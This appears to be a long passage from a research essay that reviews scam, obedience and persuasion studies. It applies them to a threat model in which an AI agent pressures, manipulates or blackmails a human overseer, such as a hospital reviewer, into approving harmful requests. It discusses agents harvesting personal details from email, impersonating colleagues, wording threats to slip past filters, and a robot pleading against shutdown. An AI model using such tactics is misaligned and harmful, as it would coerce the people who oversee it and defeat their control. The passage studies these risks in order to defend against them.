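Shame was the most common reaction among victims of Social Security scams afterward. In nearly 40 of the 600 reports, victims said they felt foolish or embarrassed, and one thought they probably deserved it for being so stupid. In the Better Business Bureau survey, 43 percent of people who had not engaged with a scammer considered scam victims gullible, as did 36 percent of those who had lost money themselves. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that such views discourage people from admitting a loss or asking for help.

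There is good evidence that shame keeps people silent after they have paid. An overseer who gave in to a threat might well not report it, which would leave the threatener free to try again. There is much less evidence that shame makes people comply. In the count of 209,344 reports, "shame" and "guilty" belong to the category of sad words, and each sad word lowered the odds of a loss by 21 percent. That category also includes words like "loss" and "abandoned", so the finding is weak evidence about shame itself.

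Shame can influence targets before they pay if they have something to hide. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) analysed 405 Reddit posts in which people asked for help with scams, often while the scam was still going on. In 47 of them, the scammer posed as a cartel or other criminal gang and threatened to harm the target over an invented offence. Contact had typically begun when the target messaged a sex work service. One person had written to a few escorts and then received a demand for $1,500, with a murder threat and enough personal details to make it frightening.

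Targets like this were often reluctant to go to the police, because they would have had to explain how the scammer found them. The scammers had threatened violence and did not need to threaten exposure, since shame already deterred these targets from seeking the most obvious source of help. Shame could deter the hospital reviewer in the same way.

Sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a person's sexual images unless they pay or obey, is closer to the reviewer's case because the threatener may really have the images. Chanenson and colleagues left it out of their sample, so the posts they studied can't show whether people facing real exposure pay more often than people threatened by an invented gang. Anonymous posts also overrepresent people who were willing to ask somebody about the threat. The most ashamed targets probably told no one, so they would be missing from both complaint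 databases and forums.

### Perceived expertise

For every type of scam whose losses the researchers could study, victims were more likely to say that the scammer had seemed official. This finding alone is nearly circular, because someone who pays a fake tax inspector has usually believed he was real. The Social Security reports are more informative because they describe what made targets believe the caller. In 44 of the 600 reports, the caller already knew personal details such as the target's Social Security number or earlier addresses. People expect the government to have this information, so it made the caller more believable, and DeLiema and Witt found that such callers were more likely to get paid. An AI agent that reads a hospital's email could easily learn comparable personal details.

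Scammers also rely on people's existing beliefs about authority. For *Can Challenging Consumers' Beliefs Protect Them From Fraud?* (2021), Honick, DeLiema and colleagues interviewed 17 people whom fraudsters had approached, ten of whom had lost money. Those who saw authorities as holding power over the individual seemed more likely to pay than those who thought people had a right to question officials. The team also interviewed two young men who had worked for 40 days at a call centre near Mumbai, posing as American tax officials. The centre left some 50,000 recorded messages a day, and by their tenth day the two had taken $57,000. According to a later report, they said they had picked Americans because many believe their government is powerful and knows more than they do.

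DeLiema and colleagues then tested the idea in a survey of 3,087 American adults, published in 2025. Respondents answered a standard questionnaire about obeying authority and said whether they had lost money to a scam in the past year. Attitudes to authority made no difference to whether people had lost money. People who thought the world unfair were more likely to have lost money, and so were people who saw wealth as a contest with winners and losers. Among the quarter of respondents who held this view of wealth most strongly, 25 percent had lost money, compared with 14 percent of the quarter who held it least strongly.

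This is evidence against the theory from the interviews, but it does not refute it. Only some of the scams in the survey used fake authority, and the analysis grouped them with romance, lottery and investment fraud. A person who obeys officials too readily may be no more likely than others to fall for a lottery scam, so averaging across all the scams could have hidden a real effect on threat scams. The survey also measured beliefs after the scam, and losing money to a stranger can make people think the world is unfair.

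Education and technical knowledge, which most professional overseers will have, seem to offer little protection against threat scams. The Better Business Bureau survey found little or no difference by education. DeLiema and Witt found no link between losing money to the Social Security scam and the share of college graduates in a person's neighbourhood, though that is only a rough stand-in for the person's own education. One of the Reddit posters had studied cybersecurity but was still frightened into paying a fake debt collector, and said that the problem had been emotional rather than technical. Cobrapost's *Retired Scientist Loses Rs 1.25 Crore To Digital Arrest Scam, 11 Arrested* (2026) describes a former director in India's ministry of electronics and information technology who reported losing 12.5 million rupees to a digital arrest.

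Single cases like these show only that technically trained people can fall for threat scams, and nobody knows how many hung up. I find it more worrying that people who rated themselves as good with money lost it more often to threats, because that finding comes from a comparison with others who faced the same kind of scam. Confident people may see less need to ask anyone for advice, and experienced overseers could easily have the same weakness.

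## Experiments on obedience and mock scams

Complaint databases leave out most people who hang up and many who pay. In a mock scam, researchers choose whom to approach and record what each person does, so the results include both groups. But mock scams are less realistic. Even a harsh one, such as a recorded warning of a tax lawsuit, is far less threatening than a stranger who holds someone's private letters.

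### A false alarm from a fictitious agency

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes a mock scam run in the autumn of 2021. The researchers tried to contact 644 older adults around Chicago, posing as a fictitious "US Retirement Protection Task Force". A live caller told them there had been unusual activity on their file and asked whether they had authorised it. The researchers also sent letters and emails with the same story, a phone number and a website. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing, but nobody had told them about this experiment.

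The team reached 203 people by phone, of whom 186 answered a call and 17 rang the number they had received. Ninety-seven were sceptical and disclosed nothing. The other 106 "converted" (16.4 percent of the whole sample and 52 percent of those reached).

Conversion is a much looser standard than compliance. People converted if they talked to the caller without scepticism, confirmed that they had not changed their account details, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Nearly three quarters of the 106, or about 38 percent of those reached, gave some personal information. Close to 5 percent of the whole sample, or about 15 percent of those reached, gave the four digits. Giving the digits is the closest of these to an overseer doing something she ought to refuse, though it is a much smaller step than approving a dangerous action.

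The call was alarming but did not threaten anyone. The supposed agency offered to help with a danger that someone else had caused. The caller also used none of the high-pressure tactics of real fraudsters, so Yu and colleagues expect that a real scam would succeed with more people.

The groups were about equally lonely, averaging 2.3 on a five-point scale among people who converted, 2.2 among the sceptics and 2.3 among those who never engaged. The size of their social networks did not differ reliably either. This conflicts with the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, in which lonely people were more likely to lose money to threats, but both results may be right. A fraudster who keeps someone on the phone all day and forbids them to talk to anybody benefits if no relative is likely to ring, whereas loneliness has little chance to matter in one short, polite call.

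Awareness of scams did differ. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean less awareness, the people who converted averaged 2.55 and the sceptics 2.25. The gap is modest, but participants took the assessment before the experiment began, so it can't come from people losing money and then reconstructing what they had known, which was the main weakness of the survey evidence on knowledge.

Of the 17 people who called the agency, 12 converted, a higher rate than among those who answered a call from it. They had had time to think and had made the effort to call, but they used the number in the agency's own letter or email. An overseer who checks an agent's claim by writing to an address the agent supplied would make the same mistake.

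The average participant was 86 and about one in eight had dementia, but there is only limited evidence that a 40-year-old hospital reviewer would do much better. *Spot the Scam* (2026) describes research on age and susceptibility as mixed, with some studies finding older adults more vulnerable and others finding little difference.

### A fake lawsuit on office telephones

For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues sent recorded scam messages, some of which carried a threat, to the office phones of 3,000 staff at Arizona State University. They used ten versions of the message and sent each to 300 people. Listeners who pressed 1 to continue heard a second recording that asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. The team counted people as possibly tricked if they entered something in response and did not say afterwards that they had disbelieved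 the call.

Six versions of the call announced that the tax authority was filing a lawsuit and would impose a penalty unless the listener acted immediately. Of the 1,800 people who received one, 89 pressed 1, 59 typed digits and about 40 were possibly tricked, which is about 2 percent of everyone called and roughly 45 percent of those who pressed 1. The 2 percent figure includes many people whose calls went to voicemail. The 45 percent figure is more than double the 20 percent payment rate among people who engaged with a fake tax demand in the Better Business Bureau survey, perhaps because people lose no money at the time they type four digits.

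The team found no clear difference between threats and promises of money. They compared two threatening versions (the lawsuit, and a salary that would not be processed) with two that promised money (a tax refund and a bonus). The threats possibly tricked 23 of 600 people and the promises 19 of 600, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four messages were labelled urgent final notices, so the comparison tests what fear adds to urgency. So few people were tricked that the test could easily have missed a difference of two percentage points, which would be large relative to rates of 3 or 4 percent.

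The apparent source of the call mattered far more. Calls that appeared to come from a university payroll office possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, compared with 3 of 600 for matching calls that appeared to come from the tax authority. Several people who disbelieved the tax calls said the agency doesn't phone like that. In the persuasion knowledge model, this is knowledge of the agent. Fewer people knew how their own payroll office behaved, and the "W-2 Administration" that supposedly called them was fictitious.

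Tu and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which women phoned 50 of their coworkers and asked for their online banking passwords, and 32 percent handed them over. Familiarity seems to help a deceiver more than a frightening story does, at least when the request is small. An AI system that a hospital uses every day is closer in familiarity to the payroll office than to the tax authority.

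### Deadlines, authority and strong emotion

Experiments that vary how official or urgent a scam seems, one feature at a time, often find little effect, although victims say that scammers seemed official and rushed them. In *Call to Claim your Prize* (2018), Wood, Liu and colleagues showed 211 American adults a letter announcing a prize. They varied whether the letter said the sender had got the reader's name from Target, Costco and Walmart or only from "our vendor", and whether it gave a firm deadline or asked for a reply as soon as possible.

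Of the participants, 48.8 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to call, even though 61 percent mentioned that the letter might be a scam. Neither the shops' names nor the deadline had an overall effect. In a fuller analysis, people whose letter had a deadline but no famous names were less willing to call than people whose letter had both, but this was one contrast among several, so it is weak evidence. People were more willing to call when they thought calling was less risky and more rewarding, as the simple weighing model predicts. Loneliness again did not predict willingness to call.

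This test was mild because the deadline was only a date on a letter, participants stated an intention without acting on it, and a shop's name carries far less authority than a police officer. Wood and colleagues suggest that a 24-hour limit or a message from the tax authority might have worked. But they also describe a field test by Fischer and colleagues, who posted letters to real households and found no reliable effect of authority on replies, although authority was prominent in both scam letters and victims' accounts. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review from 2022, states that official names and logos make older people more likely to comply, and cites work by Fischer's team in support. The field test supports that claim less than the citation suggests.

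A study of workplace email gives stronger support for the effect of authority. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, used records of nine simulated phishing emails that an organisation had sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. Phishing emails try to get people to click a harmful link or give up a password. The researchers rated each email for signs of authority and urgency, and found that employees were more likely to click when an email showed signs of authority. However, the comparison rests on only nine emails, which also differed in subject, layout and relevance to people's jobs. Raywood Burke, in *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, reads the wider research as suggesting that urgency draws more responses than authority.

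Time pressure does seem to harm judgement when the experimenter imposes it directly. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, had 224 people sort genuine emails from fraudulent ones, and those who had to answer quickly made more mistakes. Their time limit is closer to the reviewer's ten minutes than a date on a prize letter is. But the study tested whether people could spot deception, and a reviewer who recognises blackmail at once may still give in to it.

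Victims also describe strong emotion, and an experiment partly supports their accounts. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, had 231 people play a reaction game for money. The researchers rigged the game so that some players became excited by winning, others became upset by losing, and the rest stayed calm. After each round, players looked at an advertisement that American regulators had judged misleading. Excited and upset players were keener to buy than calm ones, but did not find the advertisements more believable.

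That pattern fits the idea that fear is a separate term in the decision, *F*, which changes what people do without changing how likely they think the harm is. But the effect appeared among the roughly six in ten players who had reacted to the game as intended, and people who get worked up over a rigged game may also tend to like advertisements. Losing 50 cents to the sound of a buzzer is also more annoying than frightening. Kircanski and colleagues cite earlier work in which anger made people more willing to take risks and fear made them less willing, which means the result may not carry over to threats.

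Tiredness may also make overseers on a night shift more vulnerable. In *Willing to be scammed*, Modic (2012) found that weak self-control as a lasting trait was the best overall predictor of responding to scams. However, in an experiment with 180 people, he used a task meant to reduce self-control temporarily and found no evidence that lowered self-control affected how appealing a fraudulent auction was. Deference to authority predicted people's responses in only one of his two surveys.

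These experiments give little evidence that loneliness makes people more vulnerable, and mixed evidence that authority and deadlines do. None of them tested the kind of isolation that matters most for an overseer, which is having nobody to ask when making a decision. Obedience experiments come closer to testing this.

### Milgram's variations

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning. Each volunteer played a "teacher" and had to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor, who screamed and then fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, an "experimenter" told him to continue.

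Teachers could walk out and lose nothing, so their obedience shows what the experimenter's perceived expertise and firm manner can achieve without any threat. In the model from the theory section, *H* was close to zero, and *C* was mostly the distress of hurting a stranger. Like the teachers, an overseer who approves a harmful request mostly harms someone else.

In the standard version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 62.5 percent of participants went on to give what they believed were 450-volt shocks. Psychiatrists who read the plan beforehand had predicted that one person in 800 would. Employers should therefore be wary of confident forecasts, even from experts, of how staff will behave under pressure.

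Milgram ran more than 20 versions. The ones that bear most on oversight are these.

| Version | Teachers who gave the maximum shock |
|---|---|
| Standard: experimenter in the room, learner heard through the wall | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 0 of 20 |
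| Learner sits in the same room as the teacher | 16 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switch while the teacher reads the questions | 37 of 40 |

Some teachers who received their orders by telephone kept giving the weakest shock while assuring the experimenter, who couldn't see the machine, that they were raising the voltage. An AI system also gives its orders from a distance, but it can usually tell at once whether an approval has gone through, so an overseer would have little chance to fake compliance. The telephone result therefore probably understates the effect of remote pressure on an overseer.

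When the experimenters disagreed, 18 of the 20 teachers stopped at exactly the point where the argument began. Neither experimenter had more authority than the other, and the teachers had a respectable reason to stop. The zero in the table needs correcting, though, because this part of the experiment ended at 150 volts, so not every teacher had a chance to defy the experimenter, as Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) explain in *Meta-Milgram*. They used a second part of the same session instead, and the statistics they report imply that 4 of the 20 went to the maximum, which is still less than half the usual rate.

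The last two rows of the table show that teachers obeyed less when they could see the learner, and that nearly all of them obeyed when another person pressed the switch. A reviewer who never meets the patients and only passes a request to the next stage is in both of the situations that increased obedience.

Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, so single comparisons can mislead. Haslam and colleagues pooled 740 people from 21 versions, 43.6 percent of whom obeyed to the end, and looked for features that independently affected obedience. Distance from the experimenter, disagreement between experimenters and refusal by peers all lowered it. The effect of distance looks smaller in the pooled data than in the table. Going by their statistics, about a third of teachers obeyed across the four versions in which the experimenter left, compared with 46 percent in the rest. In two of those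 four, however, a fellow participant took over the experimenter's role.

Teachers were much more likely to stop when peers refused to continue, but peers who urged them on made only a marginal difference. Most teachers were already uneasy, and presumably needed permission to stop more than encouragement to go on. Moving the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in an industrial town had no reliable effect. Explicit instructions did have an effect, since far fewer teachers chose the maximum voltage when the experimenter left the level up to them. This suggests that an AI system's direct instruction to approve something could be more dangerous than its reputation.

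### Did the teachers believe in the shocks?

Many teachers may have seen through the deception. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, about 56 percent said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24 percent thought he probably was, despite some doubts. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues reanalysed these answers in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020) and found that people who fully believed the shocks were painful were more likely to disobey. If that is right, Milgram's obedience rate overstates how many people would knowingly give a stranger painful shocks.

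The participants who reported doubts may have invented them afterwards, since someone who has gone to 450 volts has a strong motive to say he never believed the shocks were real. Nobody can settle this from a later questionnaire. But overseers can have similar doubts. Staff who know their employer runs security drills may take a strange message for a test and click "approve" to see what happens, and frequent drills will make this more common.

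In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger reported repeating part of the experiment 45 years after the original. To spare the participants, he stopped everyone at 150 volts, the point where the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's work, 79 percent of the teachers who passed that point continued to the end, so willingness to go past it is a reasonable stand-in for full obedience. Twenty-eight of Burger's 40 participants, or 70 percent, were ready to continue, against 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable version.

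Burger also had 30 people first watch another teacher, an actor, refuse at 90 volts. Nineteen of them, or 63 percent, were still ready to pass 150 volts, which is not reliably different from the 70 percent among people who saw no refusal. This suggests that a single dissenting colleague may not be enough. Milgram used two refusers, who quit after the learner had begun to protest, whereas Burger's lone refuser quit before the learner had asked to stop. A single early objection that the experimenter brushes aside seems to have much less effect than opposition at the moment of decision.

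The experimenter had four set phrases for reluctant teachers, and the last was that they had no other choice and must go on. In a later analysis of Burger's sessions, every participant who heard that phrase refused. They had already resisted three times, so the phrase may not have caused their refusal, but it did not get any of them to continue. The psychologist Alex Haslam, who is not the Haslam of the pooled analysis, argues that people in these studies were not obeying blindly but actively chose to cooperate because they believed in the purpose of the research (University of Queensland, 2014). On that view, an AI system would have more success appealing to patient safety than giving orders, and an open threat might weaken the goodwill that made people cooperate. A threat might instead frighten people into complying, which Milgram's experiments did not test because the experimenter had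 nothing to frighten participants with.

### Nurses who could ask a colleague

*An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), by Charles Hofling and colleagues, tested whether American nurses would follow an improper order during their real work. An unknown "Dr Smith" telephoned 22 nurses on their wards and asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, saying he would sign for it when he arrived shortly afterwards. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the pills, which were in fact harmless, before an observer stopped them.

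The nurses' situation closely resembles the hospital reviewer's. Each nurse was alone, the request was urgent, and the person making it had higher standing and was out of sight. Neither training nor a written rule stopped these nurses from complying. Distance weakened the authority of Milgram's experimenter but not that of the doctor, probably because doctors' orders were a routine part of the nurses' work. When Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse. This illustrates Loewenstein's claim that calm people misjudge how they will act under pressure, although no one had threatened the nurses who complied and fear may have had little to do with it.

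Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson changed the conditions in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). A caller using the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff ordered about three times the normal dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The nurses were free to talk to one another as usual. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the dose.

The fall from 95 percent to 11 percent is far too large to be chance, even in groups this small, but its cause is less clear. The nurses' opportunity to consult colleagues and their knowledge of the drug changed together, so the design can't separate their effects. A nurse who knows what 30 milligrams of Valium does can tell that the order is wrong without asking a colleague. The decade between the studies may also have mattered, if nurses had become readier to question doctors.

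Still, in both the nurse studies and Milgram's experiments, people gave in most when they faced an authority alone. They gave in far less when two experimenters disagreed, when two peers walked out, or when colleagues were at hand and the danger was familiar. The exception is Burger's study, where a single peer refusing early did not produce such a drop. I put more weight on this agreement than on any single rate because it appears both in a laboratory with strangers and on hospital wards with professionals. It also fits the Social Security reports, in which a word from a relative or friend often ended a scam that had lasted for hours.

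A colleague helps the overseer most by being available when the demand arrives and knowing enough to judge it. A colleague who had voiced general doubts about the system a month earlier would be more like Burger's refuser. However, none of these experiments gave people a secret to protect, and a reviewer who has one may prefer not to involve the colleague.

### What ethics rules keep researchers from testing

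Universities now require an ethics board to approve experiments on people. The American Psychological Association's code allows deception only when the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work, and it forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. A believable threat to expose someone's affair, end their career or hurt their child would cause such distress. Experimenters cannot solve this by getting fully informed consent, because people who know that a threat is fake will not feel threatened.

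Ethics boards do allow milder deception, within limits that affect the results. Tu and colleagues phoned each person only once and did not record which digits people typed. The university's real personnel department objected to the use of its name, so they invented one. Complaints still led the ethics board to halt the calls for about 12 hours. Yu and colleagues got permission to deceive people without asking for separate consent, but their caller applied no pressure. Burger stopped at 150 volts and screened out anyone who seemed likely to be harmed. *Shock treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) reached the maximum voltage with Milgram's own procedure, but the people giving the shocks were actors immersed in a role.

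Each safeguard removes some of what an overseer under threat would face. The published rates come from people who risked a little personal information or were free to leave, so they don't measure how many would give in to protect something they could not accept losing. Later experiments that replaced the experimenter with a robot are subject to the same limits.

The rules allow a test of whether consulting a colleague helps, a question the nurse studies left open. Staff could agree in advance to occasional drills, in which an AI system would send them a false alarm about a familiar kind of request. Half of them, assigned at random, could phone a colleague, and the other half would work alone. Some would guess that it was a drill, as some of Milgram's teachers may have guessed that the shocks were fake, but random assignment would spread them roughly evenly between the two groups.

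## Experiments in which a machine applies the pressure

Milgram's volunteers took orders from a man in a lab coat, and the hospital reviewer might find orders from software easier to refuse. Researchers began to test this with small robots, years before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation.

### Robots that gave orders, led the way and objected

Researchers at the University of Manitoba asked people to rename image files by hand, first hundreds of them and then thousands. Participants could quit at any time, but if they protested, an actor or a robot prodded them to continue. Vice's *A robot made me do it* describes the actor as a 27-year-old in a lab coat and the robot as the size of a small child. Both were called Jim, and each supervised half of the participants. Eighty-six percent of the people supervised by the actor kept working to the end, compared with 46 percent of those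 supervised by the robot.

*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared several kinds of robot and concluded that about half of people will continue a task for a robot after saying they want to stop. The study found no effect from the robot's body or from whether people thought a human was controlling it. Obedience seemed to depend more on how much authority people thought the robot had. These experiments measured how people respond to nagging. Because renaming files is dull but harmless, they can't show how many people would do something they knew to be wrong.

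*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, a 2016 paper by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes an experiment that added apparent danger. A robot first guided each volunteer through a building, and it guided half of them badly. Then artificial smoke appeared, fire alarms went off, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 volunteers followed it. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, reports the researchers' guess that volunteers saw the robot as an authority figure because they were under time pressure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

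Volunteers were put off only when the robot made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' doubts about the result. Volunteers may have sensed that they were safe, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. In any case, the robot offered an escape from a danger that seemed to come from elsewhere. An AI agent could put the reviewer in the same position without threatening her, by reporting that the medication database was about to fail and asking her to approve a repair.

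A machine can also appeal to pity. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot pleaded with 43 of them to leave it on and said it was scared. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with 1 of the other 42. Among those who switched it off, the plea raised the average hesitation from about 5 seconds to 10.

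This is the only robot experiment that concerns shutting a machine down, and a plea clearly stopped some people. But the participants had no particular reason to switch the robot off. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for it, while others said the choice was theirs or wondered what it would do next. An overseer with orders to shut a system down is much less free to act on curiosity. Horstmann and colleagues also describe a version of Milgram's experiment with a robot as the learner. Every participant went to the maximum voltage at the experimenter's urging, although many felt uncomfortable. Most people would probably obey a firm instruction from a human superior even if they pitied the machine.

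### Improper orders from software

People seem more willing to resist unethical instructions from a machine than from a person. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants, who followed such instructions less often when the supervisor was an AI. The difference also appeared in an experiment with money at stake. Participants obeyed the AI supervisor less partly because they attributed less of a mind to it.

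This result is encouraging for overseers because it involves the kind of request they should refuse. But it only tests whether people obey orders. Employees follow a supervisor's instructions because they accept that supervisors may give them, and many people evidently don't extend that acceptance to software. Blackmail can work without it, just as people hand over their wallets to a mugger without thinking he has a right to demand them.

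### Language models against paid persuaders

Language models do much better when they argue than when they give orders. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took the quiz and earned money for correct answers. Others earned money for talking them into an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. In some chats, the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI.

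When persuaders argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 percent of the time with Claude and 35 percent of the time with a human. Those percentages exaggerate the persuaders' influence, because people who took the quiz alone also got about 30 percent of the answers wrong. Claude lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points and the human persuaders by 8. In a follow-up experiment, the AI model DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

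Claude began the quiz 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. Quiz takers who remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one agreed with Claude 60 percent of the time afterward, down from 73 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People may therefore stop trusting a machine sooner than a person once they catch it misleading them. But a reviewer who has had a year of good answers from a system has had the opposite experience, and the system might need only one bad approval.

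Newer models have out-persuaded much stronger opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set several models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, got about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. The models still shifted people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. The debaters then got eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the models remained 4.1 points ahead. In the main analysis, none of the 275 human persuaders outperformed the models.

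The models' advantage seems to come from the speed and volume of their writing. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. A model held to human speed and length only tied with the coached debaters. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more opinions shifted, and participants could hardly tell when those claims were false. In ten minutes, an AI agent could give the reviewer far more reasons to approve its request than she could check.

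Among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters for elections but less for oversight, because a reviewer can approve a request in seconds, and the consequences may be permanent even if she changes her mind the next day.

Persuasion in one setting is also a poor guide to persuasion in another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that results of earlier comparisons with humans varied widely, and that the context of the conversation explains much of the variation. Unlike many overseers, people who discuss tax policy for a survey fee have no written rules to apply and no manager who will ask them about their answer.

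### From opinions to actions

Oversight depends on what overseers do, and a conversation that changes someone's opinion may not change their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in 14,779 British adults. Language models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

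The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, though it still raised it by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies increased signing most.

The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that similar pressure would be less likely to sway a reviewer who has decided to refuse a request. It might still sway a tired reviewer who is already inclined to approve, much as it swayed supporters who hadn't yet signed.

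The models also persuaded people to give up small amounts of money. In a separate experiment without the debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. However, the sums were small and went to a good cause, and neither a donation nor a signature required participants to break a rule.

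*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real fraud by simulating the early part of a romance scam, the weeks a fraudster spends befriending someone online before steering them into a fake investment. Each of 22 participants texted two partners for seven days, believing both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was a language model. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the seventh day, each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app.

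The model got 46 percent of participants to comply (about 10 people), while the human partners got 18 percent (about 4). Participants also reported trusting the model more, and they sent it most of their messages. One described it as a very good listener. Some suspected for a moment that it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denials.

A difference of six people is weak evidence for ranking machines above humans. The model also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. The university employees lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. Because the participants thought they were texting a person, the result doesn't show that people yield to something they know is a machine. The result would apply to the hospital reviewer if the agent wrote to her from a colleague's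 account.

### Whether any machine has frightened people into compliance

None of these experiments shows that a machine can frighten people into acting against their duty. They measured trust, agreement, pity and patience, mostly among people who had no duty to uphold and little to lose. Laboratory tests of blackmail by AI models had no human participants. *CogManip* (2026), a set of tests that includes emotional coercion, uses another language model as the target to avoid harming people.

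Some evidence on fear comes from the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The team used another AI model to label the tactics in each conversation about public policy. Appeals to fear were among the most common. People who faced appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs and act as the model wanted. Changes in belief were larger in conversations where the model disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings.

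This could mean that people resist when a machine tries to scare them, or that the model tried fear mainly on people who were already resisting. The correlations are exploratory and uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Warning someone that a policy will harm the country is also very different from threatening to harm them personally, because a reviewer who wrongly doubts a threat suffers the consequences herself, whereas a listener loses nothing by doubting the warning.

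The same experiments are some evidence that pressure tactics add little to ordinary argument when the stakes are low. Instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its messages containing manipulative tactics from 8.8 to 30.3 percent. But in most comparisons, the instruction did not change more minds or produce more action than giving the model a hidden goal and telling it not to deceive anyone.

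Researchers could probably run a mild version of the missing experiment within ethics rules. They could pay people to check an AI agent's requests against a written policy, and have the agent threaten to cancel part of their pay unless they approve a request the policy forbids. Participants would agree beforehand that they might lose a few pounds. If half the participants received the same messages from what they believed was a person, the experiment would show whether threats are less effective when they come from a machine. It could not show how people would respond to threats against their job or marriage.

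### Why a machine's threats might be weaker

A machine can probably coerce people almost as well without a body. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no sign that a robot's body affected obedience, and fraudsters carry out digital arrests entirely by phone and video. A body would help with threats of violence, but an AI system with access to email would more likely threaten to expose someone's secrets.

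Lack of standing matters more, at least for some threats. The experiments with AI supervisors suggest that software could not easily pose as an official threatening arrest unless it passed as human. Blackmail depends less on standing, and the perception that a machine has no mind could even make it more credible. A human blackmailer might lose his nerve or pity the victim, but people may expect a program to carry out the threat on schedule whatever they say to it. In the model of a threatened decision, that belief would increase *q*, which is how much refusing raises the chance of harm. No experiment has tested whether people think this way.

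Some people may dismiss what a machine says. In the experiment on switching off a robot, the robot's plea did not make participants with strongly negative attitudes towards robots hesitate any longer. But someone who dislikes robots might readily believe a robot's threat, so being unmoved by its pleas may not protect them from its threats.

Software can also recognise an open threat more easily than a friendly manipulation. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented tax scam conversations, full of urgent and threatening language, through the content filter Llama Guard 3, which flagged 97.6 percent of them. It flagged 2 percent of the invented romance scam conversations, all for irrelevant reasons. A hospital that filtered an agent's messages might therefore stop a crude threat before the reviewer read it. Another model had written the test conversations to fit each type of scam, so a carefully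 worded threat could be harder to catch.

### Why they might be stronger

A machine doesn't tire of a conversation. In the romance scam experiment, the model answered attentively all week and restarted the conversation when a participant went quiet. One participant called its company "almost addictive". This persistence helps build trust, and an agent could also use it to repeat a demand to an overseer on every shift.

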